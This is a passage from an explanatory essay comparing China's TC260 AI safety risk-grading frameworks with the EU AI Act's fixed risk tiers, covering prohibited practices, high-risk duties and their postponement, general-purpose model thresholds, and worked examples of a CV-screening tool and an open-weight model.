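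Wen Yuheng thinks guidance can matter without becoming law. In his CCTV News interview about version 3.0, he said that because the framework is used as a yardstick, companies should make sure they meet it first. The 2024 requirements for generative AI, for example, were only a technical document. But companies were expected to follow them in the safety assessments they submitted when filing a service, so any company that needed to file had a strong reason to comply.

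The grading scheme has no such filing process, and there is no reported case of a regulator using the five levels to judge a company. The lack of cases isn't strong evidence against Wen, because Framework 3.0 is less than three months old. A bigger difficulty is that a regulator can ask whether a company has graded its risks, but can't easily show that the company did too little about a major risk until someone has set out what "major" requires.

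Wen also expects companies that follow the framework voluntarily to earn more trust from customers. This could work for business customers such as hospitals, which can ask a supplier for its risk assessment before signing a contract. Ordinary users of a chatbot will rarely see its grade unless the company publishes it.

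## How the approach differs from the EU AI Act's risk tiers

The EU AI Act is a binding law that sorts uses of AI into categories and attaches duties to each. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers any company that sells AI systems in the European Union, including Chinese ones. Regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke marks up the changes in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

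### The categories in the Act

| Category | Examples | What the Act requires | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Social scoring, reading emotions at work or school | A ban, with some exceptions | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk AI systems (Article 6) | CV screening, exam marking, some medical devices | Detailed requirements before sale or use | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
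| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Everything else | Spam filters, film recommendations | No duties specific to the category | n/a | n/a |

For large companies, the maximum is whichever of the two amounts is higher.

The bans also cover scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person. The Omnibus added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

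A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices. Alternatively, its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections. Annex III is specific enough to include software that prices life insurance for individuals but not software that prices car insurance.

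The categories can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is a high-risk AI system, and it must also tell applicants that it is an AI.

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Their developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have extra duties if their model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which makes it a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. TC260 proposed a similar threshold for registration in Framework 1.0 but did not give a number.

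### Duties and dates for high-risk systems

Most of the work falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission, the requirements cover data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness. In practice, the provider has to:

- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, until it judges the remaining risk acceptable
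- test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance
- use relevant and representative data, and check it for bias
- write technical documentation and keep it up to date
- complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the system complies and, for most Annex III uses, register it in an EU database.

For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among these uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies.

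As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies. The Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market before the relevant deadline will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

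### The case for fixed tiers

The main practical argument for fixed tiers is legal certainty. A developer can look up its product's use in Annex III, and the same list applies across the EU. A competitor can't get lighter duties just by rating its own risks lower.

Fixed tiers also suit the protection of fundamental rights, one of the Act's stated purposes. If a biased tool denies someone a job, the wrong to that person is the same whether the tool has rejected ten people or ten million. A ban goes further by ruling out any weighing of benefits against harms, so an employer can't defend a system that reads workers' emotions by showing that it raises output and does little harm.

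These arguments have support in China too. Huang and Wang's *Tiered Governance of Artificial Intelligence under the Risk-reduction Principle* (2024), the law article that recommended borrowing from the Act, starts from AI's threat to rights such as privacy and equality. Because China's rules were fragmented, Huang and Wang wanted one statute for the whole field, with duties before, during and after a system's use. They also proposed a regulatory sandbox, especially for small and micro companies, which suggests that they saw statutory tiers as compatible with innovation.

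Huang and Wang wrote before the EU's delays, which weaken the argument from certainty because a company can find its use in the statute and still not know exactly what to do. In the Omnibus, the European Union conceded that the Act's definition of a "safety component" was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems qualified. The Commission was also due to publish guidelines on the high-risk category by 2 February 2026, but drafts were still open for comment until 23 June, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

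### The case for flexible grading

Supporters of flexible grading argue that AI changes too fast for a statute. CAICT, for example, wrote in January 2026 that AI safety needs a "dynamic" approach because rapid technical progress creates new risks and new uses create complicated problems. A standards committee can respond with a new edition, as TC260 did when it released Framework 2.0 a year after the first version.

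Flexibility is also meant to leave room for innovation. As Sheehan and Singer describe the idea, standards and model evaluations can be light-touch, change often and draw on leading technologists' expertise, so they could provide guardrails without burdensome new regulation. A start-up testing a tool on fifty users wouldn't need the same paperwork as a company serving half the country.

The EU's experience gives this view some support. Legislators had to amend the Act to ban apps that "undress" people in photographs after such apps spread. The European Commission, too, worries about excessive burdens, and its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) stress that only systems posing significant risks should count as high-risk.

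But a scheme that can be revised quickly won't necessarily become stricter. Sheehan and Singer judge that China currently gives development more weight than risk, in both rhetoric and practice. A regulator with that priority could use its flexibility mostly to lower risk grades. People harmed by AI also have less recourse when the safeguard they needed was only recommended.

### What each scheme grades

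TC260 grades individual risks in Framework 2.0 and whole applications in its draft grading standard. The EU AI Act bans certain practices, classifies systems mainly by their intended use, and treats general-purpose models separately. A hospital chatbot that might leak records and give bad advice could therefore have two different levels under Framework 2.0, one under the draft standard, and perhaps none under the Act if the Act doesn't list its use.

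Under the Act, a product's intended use is what the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This could tempt a company to understate a product's uses or to split it into harmless-looking parts. Gowling WLG, a law firm, reads the Commission's draft guidelines as preventing such splitting, since connected systems may count as a single system. The highest-level rule in the Chinese draft has a similar purpose.

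The EU AI Act's high-risk category has no levels within it, so one use can face the full set of requirements while a very similar one may face none. The Chinese framework's five levels could avoid this jump, but only if each level has its own requirements, which the framework mostly lacks so far.

The EU AI Act also involves assessing risk, though, not just consulting a list. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, much as the Chinese draft does, and providers of high-risk systems must estimate individual risks. The difference is that a low estimate doesn't usually take the system out of the high-risk category.

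### Whether scale and capability count

Application scale is one of the three factors in Framework 2.0, but it has no direct role in deciding whether a system is high-risk under Article 6 of the EU AI Act. However, when the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it must consider under Article 7 how widely people use the system and how many it could harm. The Commission can also consider the number of users when designating a model as having systemic risk, and authorities setting a fine should consider how many people the violation affected.

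Under the EU AI Act, a system's use generally matters more than its capability. A basic program that marks exams is high-risk, while a highly capable one that writes poems is not. But the criteria in Article 7 include a system's autonomy and whether a person can override it, and capability is the main test for general-purpose models. Part of that test compares a model with the most advanced ones available, so the threshold changes as new models are released, as it does in DeepSeek's policy.

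All three Chinese factors have close counterparts in Article 7, where scenario corresponds to intended purpose. The Commission uses these factors to revise a list that applies to everyone, whereas a Chinese company would use them to grade its own product. Article 7 also considers whether people can opt out, whether the harm is reversible and how much benefit the system brings.

### What the top level means

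The EU AI Act bans the AI practices in its top risk category. The top level in Framework 2.0, "extremely serious", presumably calls for the strongest controls, but none of the main English accounts of the framework says that this rating makes a system illegal.

The European Union describes the practices it bans as particularly harmful and abusive, and as contrary to its values and certain fundamental rights, so the potential for damage is not the only criterion. For example, it bans software that reads office workers' moods, which is unlikely to kill anyone, but allows a surgical system that could kill a patient, provided the system meets the requirements. The surgical system might well rank higher on a scale based only on severity.

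A Chinese assessor could also give the top level to a danger that the EU handles outside its bans. For example, help with building a biological weapon could be an extremely serious risk under Framework 2.0. The EU would more likely address it through its rules on models with systemic risk.

### Who decides and what a mistake costs

EU legislators wrote the original list of high-risk uses. The Commission can add or remove uses within the eight areas of Annex III, but adding a new area takes new legislation. In China, each sector's regulator is meant to adapt the grading. The EU also leaves some products to sector rules. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under their own safety laws, and the Omnibus moved machinery to the same arrangement.

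In both systems, the company usually makes the first judgement about its own product. An EU provider that thinks an Annex III system isn't high-risk must write down its reasons before selling it, register the system and show the assessment to authorities on request. China Briefing's account of the Chinese draft doesn't mention a comparable duty to register a low grade.

The two systems differ more in the consequences of a wrong grade. An EU provider that wrongly decides its system isn't high-risk and skips the requirements could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover once the rules apply. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%. A wrong grade under the Chinese framework carries no penalty of its own, though the company may still have broken another law.

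A cautious company that grades its system's risk too high under the Act might spend months on documentation it doesn't need. A Chinese company that makes the same mistake can correct it more easily, since few duties depend on the grade yet.

### The CV-screening tool under the Act

The CV-screening tool is hard to grade under the Chinese draft because the result depends on how an assessor judges severity and the manager's role. The EU result is much clearer because Annex III lists AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so the tool is high-risk both at the firm with thirty employees and on the national platform.

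The small firm's supplier might claim the exemption in Article 6(3), which covers Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. The supplier could argue that the tool only prepares a ranking for the manager.

This argument would almost certainly fail. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. Ranking applicants by their CVs fits that definition. A tool that only converted CVs into the same file format would have a much better chance of qualifying.

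Company size still affects the maximum fine. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two amounts. A supplier with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most 3% of that, or €60,000, while a large platform that supplied its own tool and had a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million.

The classification is clear, but it doesn't reflect that the platform's tool could harm far more people. The supplier has to assess this in its risk management, which raises some of the same questions about severity that an assessor in China faces. Under the timetable, the supplier can also keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements if it sells its first copy in November 2027.

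### A downloadable model with no fixed use

An open-weight model is harder for both schemes because its developer can't know what people will do with it. Suppose a company releases one with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, after training it on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb puts the training at six calculations per parameter per token:

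6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

A model trained with about 6.5 × 10²⁴ calculations is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for presuming systemic risk. If its licence is free and open and the developer publishes the weights and basic information about the model, the developer doesn't have to provide the usual technical documentation. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Training the model on twice as much text would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations. The Act would then presume systemic risk, and the developer would lose the documentation exemption and have to notify the Commission within two weeks.

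The number of calculations used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger, since better training methods can produce a more capable model with less computing. The Act allows for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and by letting a developer argue that a model above it is an exception.

If someone builds a CV screener on the model, the screener is high-risk whatever the model's status. The screener's provider needs information about the model, and the Act requires the provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on what information and help the supplier will give. The Act exempts suppliers of most free, open-source components from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Such agreements seem hard to arrange for a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

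The Chinese draft grades applications, so the model would probably get no level until someone used it. Framework 2.0 may suit such a model better because it grades risks. Sheehan and Singer report that 2.0 warns of criminals using open-source models to train "malicious models", and a regulator could grade that risk without waiting for an application. But the assessor would have to guess at both the scenario and the scale. Almost every capable model would move towards "extremely serious" if the assessor assumed the worst use, and a dangerous model could look harmless if they assumed a typical one.

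The timing matters because nobody can recall weights that people have copied. An EU developer must notify the Commission once it knows that its model will meet the capability test for systemic risk, which may be before release. Under the Chinese draft, a model might receive its first grade only after someone has downloaded it and built a product with it.
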